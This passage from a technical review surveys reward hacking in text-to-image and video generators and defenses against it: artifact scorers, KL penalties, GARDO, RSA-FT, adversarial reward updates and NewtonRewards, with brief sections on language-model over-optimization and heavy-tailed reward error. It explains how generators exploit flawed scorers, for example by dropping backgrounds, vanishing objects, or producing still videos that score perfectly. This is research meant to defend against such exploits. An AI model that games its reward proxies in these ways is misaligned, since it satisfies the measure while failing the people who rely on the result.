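Hong and colleagues' results on WISE are a better test because GPT-4o was not part of the reward. The larger Janus-Pro scored 0.57 for realism when trained with HPS and Grounding DINO together, 0.47 with HPS alone, 0.52 with the detector alone, and 0.55 before this training. Combining the two rewards therefore avoided the loss of realism that each caused alone, but it improved little on the original generator, and malformed objects remained common.

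#### Missing backgrounds

Mixing scorers also helped with a degenerate solution that Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) report in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*. They used GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains the requested objects in, for example, the right number or color. Their method trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partly denoised image, so it can reward the particular denoising steps that improve the predicted reward, whereas DDPO gives every step the same credit.

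Training on GenEval alone raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.20 to 0.98. Both scores were measured without classifier-free guidance, which makes the starting score unusually low. After training, the generator drew the right objects but often simplified the scene or left out the background. GenEval does not check backgrounds, and a plain background probably makes objects easier to detect.

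When Liang and colleagues added HPS to the reward, their example images kept the requested objects and showed richer scenes, but this evidence doesn't include human ratings. In a separate run that also included CLIP, GenEval still reached 0.92, but HPS rose only to 0.31, compared with 0.36 when it was the only reward. Different rewards can have very different scales, so the second network needed a separate output for each one. In a test on an older version of Stable Diffusion, all three scores were lower when the rewards shared a single output.

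Adding HPS made the hacking milder and delayed it, but the shortcuts could still dominate with enough training. A KL penalty mainly slowed the process, since generators with and without it showed similar faults once they reached similar rewards. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend stopping training early.

### Penalizing defects directly

Hong and colleagues filled the gap in their ensembles with a scorer for malformed objects, ArtifactReward. It consists of a frozen vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and a carefully chosen question about whether the image contains unrealistic defects. The score is

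R = p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

Here p_yes and p_no are the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no". If they are 0.6 and 0.2, the image scores 0.25.

A program improved the question using about 200 labeled images. In each round, it collected images the model had misjudged, generated an explanation of the errors, rewrote the question, and kept the versions that worked best. The final question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

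ArtifactReward favored the clean image in 161 of the 202 pairs, an accuracy of 80 percent. Unlike the other scorers, it used a question tuned on examples of this kind, so its effect on training is better evidence than this accuracy. The table gives GPT-4o's WISE grades for the larger Janus-Pro.

| Reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
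| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| ORM and ArtifactReward | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS, Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Realism improved in every case, by 0.06 to 0.19. Aesthetic grades usually fell, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated color. Even T2I-R1, an existing training method that combines four scorers, gained realism when they added ArtifactReward (from 0.59 to 0.65). Choosing a scorer for the fault that the others missed therefore helped more than just having several scorers.

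The gains were less consistent on a second benchmark. For the larger generator trained with HPS and Grounding DINO, adding ArtifactReward lowered the visual quality grade from 0.462 to 0.456. All these benchmarks used models as judges, and those models may share some of Qwen's weaknesses. ArtifactReward is also a frozen scorer, so longer training could lead the generator to produce defects that it misses.

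*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* extends this approach to a list of known hacks. A vision-language model answers a specific question about each one. To detect garbled writing, the model needs only the new image. To detect gradual changes, such as a drift toward photorealism, it compares the new image with one that the frozen original generator made from the same prompt. The comparison lets developers penalize a change that would look normal in a single image. However, developers have to notice each hack before they can write a question about it. The same vision-language model also supplies the rewards for following the prompt, so a weakness in it could affect both the reward and the check.

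## Limiting the optimizer: KL penalties, uncertainty gates and smoother or updated rewards

Several defenses are meant to limit the damage from undiscovered flaws in a scorer. The most common is the KL penalty, which keeps the generator close to the reference model. Newer methods apply the penalty only to suspicious images, smooth the reward, or retrain the scorer while the generator learns.

### How a KL penalty changes the odds

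With a penalty of strength β, training maximizes

E[ R(x) ] − β D_KL( p ‖ p_ref )

Here p is the distribution of images from the generator in training, p_ref is that of the reference model, and R(x) is the proxy reward of image x. Writing out the divergence and rearranging gives

β log Z − β D_KL( p ‖ p* ), where p*(x) = p_ref(x) exp( R(x)/β ) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities in p* add up to 1. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible generator is p*. Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, give this solution for diffusion models. *GARDO* uses it to compare two images:

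p*(x₁) / p*(x₂) = [ p_ref(x₁) / p_ref(x₂) ] × exp( (R(x₁) − R(x₂)) / β )

Suppose a bad image is a million times less likely than a good one under the reference model, but scores 2 points higher. At β = 0.2, exp(2/β) is about 22,000, so the bad image is still only about 0.02 times as likely as the good one after optimization. At β = 0.1, exp(2/β) is about 485 million, so the bad image is about 485 times more likely. The two are equally likely near β = 0.145.

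The penalty also offsets only 2.3β points of reward for each tenfold drop in an image's probability under the reference model. If the optimizer finds an equally rare bad image that scores 3 points higher instead of 2, that image is favored by about 3 to 1 even at β = 0.2. The formula penalizes rare good images as much as equally rare bad ones, so a penalty strong enough to keep out nonsense can also prevent the model from learning skills that the reference model lacks.

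For image generators, developers usually compute the penalty at each denoising step and add up the results, as in the objective in *Flow-DPPO* (2026). At each step, the model being trained and the reference model each draw the next image from a normal distribution. If the two distributions have the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence between them is ‖μ − μ_ref‖² / (2σ²), where μ and μ_ref are the means predicted by the trained model and the reference model.

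#### Finding a strength without retraining

Nobody knows the right β in advance, and the usual way to find it is to train the generator several times. Manujith and colleagues avoid this by mixing two models during sampling. Multiplying p_ref raised to the power 1 − λ by the tuned model's p* raised to the power λ gives a distribution proportional to

p_ref(x) exp( λR(x)/β )

This is the solution for a penalty of strength β/λ, so a generator trained at β = 2,000 and mixed with λ = 0.4 should behave like one trained at 5,000. (These values are so large because the scale of β depends on the training method and the units of the reward.) The sampler only approximates this solution, by applying the mixture at each step. When both models use the same noise level, it averages their predicted means with weights 1 − λ and λ.

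Manujith and colleagues tested this on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, using PickScore, a version of CLIP trained on people's choices between images. Across 15 comparisons, the mixed model's average score differed from that of a model trained at the target strength by a median of 0.00028, while the scores had a standard deviation of 0.0014. Raising λ above 1, which imitates a weaker penalty than the one used in training, eventually produced artifacts like those of reward hacking.

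### Over-optimization in language models

The most careful measurements of what a KL penalty achieves come from language models. Gao and colleagues, who used one large scorer in place of human judges, found that true quality follows simple curves as a model moves away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in quality is

Best of N: d (a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

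The constants a and b depend on the scorer. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Larger scorers and more preference data raised true quality, but scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing.

Gao and colleagues found that, for any given divergence from the starting model, true quality was the same with or without a KL penalty. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point, which they compare to early stopping. They caution that the result may depend heavily on training settings.

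If that holds generally, a developer could get the same benefit by saving the model regularly and choosing the version that a held-out judge rates best. A penalty would still be convenient because it makes training settle instead of continuing past the best version.

#### Rare outputs with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), also on language models, shows that a KL penalty can fail completely if the scorer makes extreme errors too often. The paper treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

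Suppose the proxy reward's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference model. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion outputs. A tuned model that produces such outputs once in a thousand raises its average proxy reward by at least 10, yet its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.02. If it produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs instead, the gain is still at least 10, but the divergence falls to 0.0003. The average proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the KL divergence stays close to zero. The other outputs, and therefore average quality, hardly change.

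With a light tail, such as one where the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), both strategies would require about 10 units of divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

They then examined two open-source scorers of text and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring text also found no extreme scores. Producing the search's best text in 1 percent of responses would add about 13 units of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They attribute the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues saw to a dependence between error and quality, since outputs with large errors also tend to be bad.

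This second explanation probably matters more for image generators. A text reader's accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so its errors cannot be enormous, yet generators still hack it. A plain background may make a sign easier to read but the picture worse. KL penalties do not guarantee protection when the reader's score and the picture's quality are linked in this way.

### KL penalties in image training

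*Flow-GRPO* (2025) applied GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method used for language models, to flow-matching models, which are close relatives of diffusion models. GRPO generates a group of images for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The paper reports that a suitable KL penalty prevents reward hacking, and that a generator trained with the penalty can still match the reward of one trained without it if it trains for longer.

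*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports figures consistent with the claim that the KL penalty reduces reward only slightly. Flow-GRPO raised PickScore from 22.34 to 23.41 without the penalty and to 23.31 with it. It is less clear that the penalty improved the images, since the penalized version scored slightly higher on ImageReward (1.28 against 1.24) but lower on aesthetics (5.92 against 6.15).

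In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, the same method did much worse with a penalty. PickScore reached 21.84 with the penalty and 22.82 without it, and text-reading accuracy reached 0.80 instead of 0.91. The paper calls the penalty fragile because a large β blocks learning and a small one does not prevent hacking. Its runs may have been too short for the penalized generator to catch up.

When runs are compared after the same number of steps, a penalty may look safer only because it has allowed less optimization. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) compares generators at equal reward instead. It also generates 64 images per prompt to measure their variety, since scoring images one at a time cannot show that they are nearly identical.

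Liang and colleagues saw similar faults at similar rewards with and without a penalty, which supports the comparison with early stopping. The results in *GARDO* support it only in part. They come from training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, the benchmark that checks for requested objects, with another reinforcement learning method, DiffusionNFT. HPSv3, a recent scorer of human preference, was held out of training.

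| Training | Steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 | 13.70 |

As the penalized generator caught up on GenEval, its HPSv3 score fell, but at 0.90 on GenEval it still scored far better on HPSv3 than the unpenalized generator did at 0.94. Unless HPSv3 scores drop very steeply over the last few points of GenEval, the penalty must have done more than slow the hacking. It did not preserve variety, which fell by more than a third in every run.

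### Rewards for each denoising step

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the problem to giving every denoising step the score of the finished image, as methods such as DDPO do. Its method, TDPO (temporal diffusion policy optimization), trains a small second network, the critic, to predict that score from each partly denoised image. The reward for a step is the final score minus the critic's prediction.

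TDPO also updates the generator after every step, 100 times per round of training, whereas standard DDPO updates it twice per round. Updating DDPO 100 times per round made it learn faster too, but worsened the over-optimization.

Zhang and colleagues then examined the critic's neurons for signs that it had overfitted to early training. They divided the neurons into active ones and dormant ones, whose output was always zero, and periodically reset one group or the other to random starting weights. Resetting the active neurons reduced over-optimization, while resetting the dormant ones, which earlier work on reinforcement learning had recommended, made it worse. The researchers suggest that dormant neurons limit overfitting, but they do not test this directly.

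The TDPO experiments measured hacking by plotting a held-out score against the training reward, so that methods could be compared at equal reward. When Stable Diffusion was trained on the aesthetic score, the version with resets kept a higher ImageReward score than versions with a KL penalty or no resets. At an aesthetic score of about 7, images from DDPO and a reward-gradient method had converged on similar styles, backgrounds and sunlight, while TDPO's were more varied.

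These comparisons use other preference models and example images, not human ratings. A later paper, *Explore or Converge?* (2026), shows example images in which TDPO loses variety and much of the prompt's meaning at a reward similar to that of the paper's own method. Rewarding each step separately therefore doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking.

### GARDO: penalizing only suspicious images

An ordinary KL penalty constrains the generator on every image, including those the proxy scores correctly. *GARDO* applies the penalty only to images whose proxy reward appears too high compared with the scores from other scorers.

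For each image, it calculates

U(x) = w( R(x) ) − average of w( R_n(x) )

Here w is the share of other images in the batch that this image outscores, R is the proxy reward, and the R_n are two other scorers, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. Suppose an image beats 95 percent of the batch on text accuracy, 30 percent on aesthetics and 20 percent on ImageReward. Its U is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, which is suspiciously high. An image that ranks higher on average with the other two scorers than with the proxy gets a negative U and is not penalized.

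Training starts by penalizing the 10 percent of images with the highest U. This share grows by a tenth if the batch's average U rises above its range over the last 20 rounds, and shrinks by a tenth if the average falls below that range. In the experiments, the share stayed at around 10 percent.

#### A reference model that moves

GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever the divergence passes a small threshold, or after 100 updates at most. This stops the penalty from growing until it blocks further learning. But each replacement resets the measured divergence to zero, so the penalty slows the generator's drift without limiting how far it can eventually go.

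Limiting how fast the model changes may still help. The reinforcement learning algorithm that Gao and colleagues used on language models discourages large changes from a recent version of the model. They observed that this seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty on distance from the original model, but could not explain why.

GARDO also changes GRPO to give extra weight to above-average images that differ from the others in their group, and it stops dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation. That division pushes two images that score 0.900 and 0.902 apart as strongly as two that score 0.2 and 0.8, so training amplifies meaningless differences.

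#### Results with a text reader

The main test trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write requested words in its images, with optical character recognition (OCR) as the scorer. Only the first GRPO run in the table divides by the standard deviation.

| Training | Steps | Text accuracy | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0 | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
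| Standard GRPO, no penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 600 | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 600 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 22.31 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

After 600 steps, GARDO matched the text accuracy of unpenalized training, and its held-out scores, PickScore and HPSv3, were about the same as the original generator's. By 1,400 steps, both had slipped slightly below their starting values, so longer training may still lead to reward hacking. The paper also reports good aesthetic and ImageReward scores, but these two scorers control the gate, so they are not independent evidence.

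GARDO's protection was weaker on GenEval. It scored 0.95, the same as unpenalized GRPO, but its HPSv3 score fell from 9.70 to 9.27. HPSv3 fell to 6.73 without any defense and rose to 10.17 with an ordinary KL penalty, although the generator trained with that penalty reached only 0.81 on GenEval. None of these experiments included human ratings.

The clearest benefit of penalizing fewer images appeared in a counting task. The researchers trained generators to draw up to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original generator succeeded 1 percent of the time. Success rose to 9 percent after training with an ordinary penalty of 0.04, to 28 percent without a penalty, and to 38 percent with GARDO. A strong penalty on every image held back a new skill, as the solution for p* predicts.

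### RSA-FT: taking gradients from a smoothed reward

Kim and Sim treat reward hacking as an adversarial attack that the generator carries out on its scorer. Their method, RSA-FT (reward sharpness-aware fine-tuning), leaves the scorer's weights alone and replaces the score of an image with the lowest score in its neighborhood:

r_flat(x) = min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of r(x + δ)

If an image scores well only because of a precise pattern of pixels, a small change will lower the score sharply, and r_flat will be low. An image that scores well for its content should lose little. CLIP-guided generators used the same idea when they averaged the score over altered copies of an image, but RSA-FT looks for the nearby image with the lowest score.

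Finding the exact minimum would be too slow, so each training update approximates it:

1. The generator makes an image x.
2. The scorer's gradient shows which small change to the pixels lowers the score fastest, and the method makes a change δ of length ρ in that direction.
3. It also finds the small change ε to the generator's weights that lowers the score fastest.
4. It generates the image again with the changed weights, adds δ, and uses the gradient of that image's score to update the original weights.

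RSA-FT would do nothing for a perfectly linear scorer, because the worst change would lower every image's score by the same amount and leave the gradient the same. It can help only where the gradient changes over short distances, for example around a narrow peak in the score.

To check whether such peaks matter, Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the preference scorer HPS and measured sharpness, which is how much the score dropped under the worst small change. Over training, sharpness correlated with PickScore at −0.80 and with ImageReward at −0.67. Quantities that drift during training can correlate without one causing the other, so the effect of removing the sharpness is stronger evidence.

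The table gives results for two reward-gradient methods, DRaFT and AlignProp, which differ mainly in how many denoising steps the gradients pass through. The training reward was HPS, shown here multiplied by 100.

| Method | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT with RSA-FT | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
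| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

AlignProp alone raised HPS but lowered PickScore, a typical sign of reward hacking. With RSA-FT, both rose. The training reward also rose much more than with AlignProp alone, whereas a defense that only restrained the optimizer would probably lower it. AlignProp alone had made little progress on HPS, so part of the gain probably comes from steadier training. For ReFL, which already worked well, PickScore rose only from 21.96 to 22.13.

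RSA-FT does not consistently keep the generator near the reference model either. It reduced ReFL's drift, measured by FID against the original generator's images, from 76.4 to 48.7, but increased the drift of another method, DRTune, from 88.8 to 92.9. Kim and Sim also ran a study with 17 human raters, which they describe as too small for firm conclusions.

### Updating the scorer during training

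*The Image as Its Own Reward* trains the generator and scorer against each other, much as in a GAN and in AdvFD, to correct the scorer's flaws as the generator exploits them. Its method, Adv-GRPO, needs a set of good example images. The experiments used eight per prompt from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator.

With PickScore as the reward, the method compares the average score of the generator's images with that of the examples. If the generator's images score higher, it takes this as a sign of hacking and updates the last two layers of PickScore's image network to reduce

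−E[ log R(x_example) ] − E[ log( 1 − R(x_generated) ) ]

This raises the scores of the examples and lowers those of the generated images. The generator then has to find another way to earn reward, ideally by making images more like the examples.

A text reader follows fixed rules, so it cannot be updated in this way. For text accuracy, the method adds a second reward, the CLIP similarity between the generated image and an example. The strong human preference for the resulting images therefore supports using example images, not updating the scorer.

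A third version uses DINO, the image network trained without captions. DINO stays frozen, but a small classifier on top of it keeps learning to tell generated images from examples, using features of the whole image and of random patches.

Twelve expert raters compared pairs of images for 100 prompts in each setting. Flow-GRPO, trained without updates to the scorer, was the main competing method, and Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) was the original generator.

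| Adv-GRPO's reward | Rival | Question | Adv-GRPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated PickScore | Flow-GRPO with PickScore | Image quality | 70.0% |
| Updated PickScore | SD3 | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
| Text accuracy and CLIP similarity | SD3 | Agreement with prompt | 77.6% |
| DINO with updated classifier | SD3 | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
| DINO with updated classifier | Flow-GRPO with DINO similarity | Image quality | 66.3% |
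| DINO with updated classifier | Flow-GRPO with DINO similarity | Aesthetics | 75.2% |

Adv-GRPO and Flow-GRPO reached almost the same PickScore (22.78 and 22.82), so Adv-GRPO's 70 percent win rate came at nearly equal reward. But only Adv-GRPO had access to the example images, which may explain some of its lead. The comparison with DINO similarity is fairer, because that reward also measures closeness to the examples. Adv-GRPO still won clearly, which is the best evidence here that updating the reward helps. Adv-GRPO also beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning in more than 70 percent of comparisons for both quality and aesthetics.

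Updating PickScore did not remove its biases. Raters found the resulting images more attractive than SD3's but lower in quality. The DINO version improved on SD3 in aesthetics, quality and agreement with the prompt.

Unlike a frozen scorer, an updated one can learn to give every generated image a low score, including the good ones. This is how LipGAN's discriminator came to detect artifacts instead of mismatched lips. Updating PickScore only when generated images outscore the examples limits this risk. The examples also determine what counts as good, so the generator learned to draw anime when the examples were anime pictures.

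### What the defenses require

Training against a frozen scorer needs only the generator, the scorer and some prompts. Each defense adds something.

| Defense | Extra models or data | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | The reference model | Comparing the two models' predictions; choosing β |
| TDPO with resets | A critic | Training the critic and resetting its active neurons |
| GARDO | A reference model, two more scorers and a DINO network | Scoring every image several times |
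| RSA-FT | None | Extra gradient calculations for every update |
| Adv-GRPO | Good example images | Training part of the scorer or a classifier |

The choice also depends on the scorer. RSA-FT needs the scorer's gradients, so the published version cannot work with a text reader or an object-counting program. TDPO's critic reuses the scorer's internal features, which a fixed rule does not have. KL penalties and GARDO work with any score, but *GARDO* does not settle whether its extra scorers would be practical for video, where generating and judging each sample takes far more computation than for images.

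## Optical flow as a physics reward: NewtonRewards

A KL penalty can keep a generator away from a bad output for a while, but it does not change which output scores highest under the proxy's formula. *What about gravity in video generation?* (Le, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents NewtonRewards, a method that trains video generators to follow Newton's laws of motion and measures motion with RAFT, a frozen optical-flow estimator. The researchers ran into this problem when they optimized the motion formula by itself and objects disappeared from the videos.

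### How RAFT estimates motion

Teed and Deng (2020), in *RAFT*, built a network that takes two consecutive frames and outputs a horizontal and a vertical displacement for every pixel. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each frame into a grid at one-eighth of the original resolution, with 256 features at each position.
2. The network multiplies the features of every position in the first frame by those of every position in the second and adds up the products. A large total means that the two places look alike. Two frames of 512 by 512 pixels have 4,096 positions each, which makes about 16.8 million comparisons.
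3. The network starts from the guess that nothing has moved. For each position, it looks up the comparisons around the guessed destination, at several scales, and corrects the guess.
4. It repeats the correction, 12 times during training and usually 24 or 32 times in tests, and then enlarges the result to full resolution.

Training reduced the difference between these guesses and the true displacements, with later guesses counting more. RAFT learned first from two synthetic datasets, FlyingChairs and FlyingThings, and then from the animated film *Sintel* and driving footage. On the harder version of the Sintel test, its estimates were off by 2.86 pixels on average. Teed and Deng write that the best systems have difficulty with fast objects, hidden surfaces, motion blur and surfaces without texture.

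RAFT estimates how far a ball moved between two frames, whether the ball is falling or floating upward. It was not trained in physics, so NewtonRewards has to supply the physics in a formula.

### The constant-acceleration formula

NewtonRewards covers five motions: free fall, a horizontal throw, a throw at an angle, and sliding down or up a ramp with friction. In each, the forces on the object stay constant, so its acceleration should too. The flow φ(t), in pixels per frame, stands for velocity. Constant acceleration means that the velocity changes by the same amount from each frame to the next, so the penalty is

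R = ‖ φ(t+1) − 2φ(t) + φ(t−1) ‖²

The expression inside the bars is the *residual*. Some short sequences of vertical flow show what the formula rewards. Downward motion is positive.

| Flow (pixels per frame) | Motion | Residuals | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Steady downward acceleration | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | Jerky fall | −3, 3 | 18 |
| ⅓, 1, ⅔, 1⅓ | The same jerky fall at a third of the speed | −1, 1 | 2 |
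| −1, −2, −3, −4 | Steady upward acceleration | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | A motionless object, or no object | 0, 0 | 0 |

A perfect flow estimator would return the same numbers, so a motionless video is a degenerate solution. The formula also doesn't include the strength or direction of gravity, so an object that accelerates toward the ceiling gets a perfect score.

The third row helps explain why an optimizer would find the degenerate solution so easily. Cutting the speed to a third cuts the penalty to a ninth, even though the motion is just as jerky. Each small reduction in speed lowers the penalty, so the optimizer can reach a completely still video gradually rather than by chance.

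Correct videos do not always score zero. An object that falls and then lands might have flows of 1, 2, 3 and 0, which gives a residual of −4 at the landing. This matters because Le and colleagues used two-second clips and dropped objects from at most 1.5 meters, a fall that takes about 0.55 seconds.

Applying the formula to whole frames creates another problem, because a flow field records motion at fixed positions and does not follow the object. Suppose an object 10 pixels wide crosses the picture at a steady 5 pixels per frame. A pixel in its path might have flows of 0, 5, 5 and 0, which give residuals of −5 and −5 even though the object never changes speed. Applied literally, the formula gives an empty scene a better score than one with a correctly moving object.

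### Training without the mass term

Le and colleagues fine-tuned Open-Sora v1.2, an openly available video generator, on 50,000 simulated videos, 10,000 for each kind of motion. The camera and background stayed still in every clip. The generator received a text description and the first four frames, and had to produce the rest of a 32-frame video.

They then applied reward-gradient fine-tuning against the frozen RAFT. The full method adds a second penalty, the *mass term*, which compares the generated frames with the simulated ones. To see what each penalty contributed, they also trained with the motion penalty alone and with the mass term alone.

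For evaluation, a separate network, SAM 2, outlined the object in each generated frame. The table compares the object's position, outline, velocity and acceleration with those in the simulated video. Mean speed comes from a separate analysis. Lower errors and higher overlap are better.

| Training | Position error | Overlap of outlines | Velocity error | Acceleration error | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
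| Simulated videos only | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.279 | 3.32 | 0.102 |
| With mass term only | 0.111 | 0.115 | 0.279 | 3.33 | Not reported |
| With motion penalty only | 0.106 | 0.117 | 0.274 | 2.53 | 0.034 |
| With both (NewtonRewards) | 0.096 | 0.127 | 0.263 | 3.04 | 0.071 |

With the motion penalty alone, objects barely moved or vanished, and mean speed fell by two-thirds. Yet this version reduced acceleration error by 23.75 percent, compared with 8.46 percent for the full method, so a developer choosing between the two by that metric would have picked the motion penalty alone. This version also beat the starting generator on the other four metrics, including one for the object's shape, which is not in the table.

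The way the metric measures acceleration probably accounts for much of this. It takes the second difference of the object's position and, at 16 frames per second, multiplies it by 16², or 256, so tiny jitters become large errors. If positions are fractions of the frame's width, random jitter of 0.4 percent in each direction would alone produce an error of about 3.5, slightly more than the starting generator's total error. An object that hardly moves may jitter less and score better, even though its acceleration is wrong. The result also depends on how the evaluation treats frames where the object has vanished and so has no position.

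The training penalty is a clearer warning sign when compared with the amount of motion. Le and colleagues report mean horizontal and vertical residuals that add up to 0.00165 for the starting generator, 0.00132 with the motion penalty alone and 0.00071 with both terms. Divided by mean speed, these totals become 0.016, 0.039 and 0.010. Relative to its speed, the remaining motion in the collapsed version, trained with the motion penalty alone, was more than twice as uneven as before training.

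These figures also show that the collapse was incomplete. A still video would have no residual, but the version trained on the motion penalty alone ended with a larger total residual than the full method, and its horizontal residual nearly doubled. This may be partly because an object that vanishes in mid-flight causes a sudden change in flow.

The full method also reduced mean speed, by about 30 percent. That could be a correction, if the starting generator moved objects too fast, or a milder form of the same hack. The mean speed of the simulated videos would help show which, but the analysis doesn't include it.

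### What the mass term does

The mass term uses V-JEPA 2, a video network trained without human labels, to turn frames into features. It penalizes the squared distance between the features of each generated frame and those of the matching simulated frame:

R_mass = (1/T) Σ ‖ z_gen(t) − z_sim(t) ‖²

Here T is the number of frames and z stands for the features. Le and colleagues reason that a heavier object accelerates less under the same force, and that an object's appearance gives clues to its material and therefore its mass.

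This name has little basis in physics, because mass cancels out in all five motions. A falling object accelerates at g whatever it weighs. On a ramp of angle θ with friction coefficient μ, the paper gives the acceleration as g(sin θ − μ cos θ), which does not contain mass either. The term works because an empty frame has different features from a frame with a cube in it. It resembles the reconstruction loss in Wav2Lip, which tied every generated face to a real one.

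Imitating the simulated features does not explain the whole improvement. The five metrics improved by an average of 0.25 percent with the mass term alone, 8.10 percent with the motion penalty alone, and 9.75 percent with both. The mass term seems to have taught the generator little about motion but blocked the easiest way to exploit the reward.

But the mass term needs a simulation of the same scene, while the motion penalty needs only the generated video. Le and colleagues argue that their approach is general because developers could write a similar constraint for any physical quantity a network can estimate. In this experiment, though, the constraint was safe to optimize only when a simulation was also available. For a prompt such as "a cat jumps off a wall", a developer would first have to simulate the cat or find another way to keep it visible in the video.

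One answer is to train the generator on simulations, since it needs no reference once trained, and hope that what it learns carries over to real videos. Le and colleagues tested this on 361 real videos of falling objects. Errors in position, shape, velocity and acceleration fell by just 1 to 2.5 percent. Overlap with the real object's outline rose by 18.7 percent, but only from 0.020 to 0.024, where 1 would be a perfect match. Le and colleagues did not ask people to rate the videos.

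### PISA's flow, depth and segmentation rewards

The real videos came from PISA, an earlier project on falling objects. Li, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *PISA Experiments*, also fine-tuned Open-Sora on simulated videos, then optimized one of three rewards. Each compares the generated video with the simulated one:

- The flow reward uses RAFT and penalizes differences in motion at each pixel.
- The depth reward uses Depth Anything V2, which estimates each pixel's distance from the camera, and penalizes differences in distance.
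- The segmentation reward uses SAM 2 to outline the falling object and measures how far the outline overlaps the correct one.

A still video cannot maximize the flow reward, because the object in the reference moves. The results below include simulated videos with objects absent from the generator's training data.

| Reward | Position error, simulated | Overlap, simulated | Position error, real | Overlap, real |
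|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.028 | 0.129 | 0.076 | 0.139 |
| Flow | 0.022 | 0.071 | 0.067 | 0.136 |
| Depth | 0.022 | 0.096 | 0.067 | 0.129 |
| Segmentation | 0.032 | 0.145 | 0.075 | 0.142 |

The flow reward brought objects closer to the right path but cut overlap on unseen simulated objects by 45 percent. Li, Michel and colleagues use overlap to measure whether objects persist. In their example videos, objects sometimes became blurry or disappeared after a collision.

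The flow reward would allow this even with a reference, because a real object at rest has zero flow, and so does an empty floor. The generated object can therefore vanish after landing without lowering the reward, as long as it falls correctly first. A missing object does affect the depth reward, but a small object covers few pixels, so the effect is small. Only the segmentation reward increased overlap, but it also optimized overlap, and it slightly increased the position error on unseen objects.

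When Le and colleagues trained with PISA's rewards on their own five motions, the flow reward did better on overlap, raising it by 6.9 percent. It also lowered acceleration error by 18 percent, more than the full NewtonRewards did. It produced large gains in free fall but much worse results on the downward ramp. The different overlap results in the two studies suggest that the flow reward's side effects depend on the training setup as well as on its formula.

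Comparing a video with a single reference can penalize other correct videos. PISA's generator receives only the first frame, which doesn't show whether an object is small and near or large and far away. The distant object may be higher off the ground and take longer to fall, so several videos can be correct, but each of these rewards favors the one that the simulator produced. NewtonRewards reduces the ambiguity by giving the generator four frames.

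### Could a generator hide motion from RAFT?

The vanishing objects are a degenerate solution. In an adversarial solution, an object would visibly lurch while RAFT estimated smooth motion or none. The reported results of these training experiments include no such case, but researchers have produced the effect by attacking flow estimators directly.

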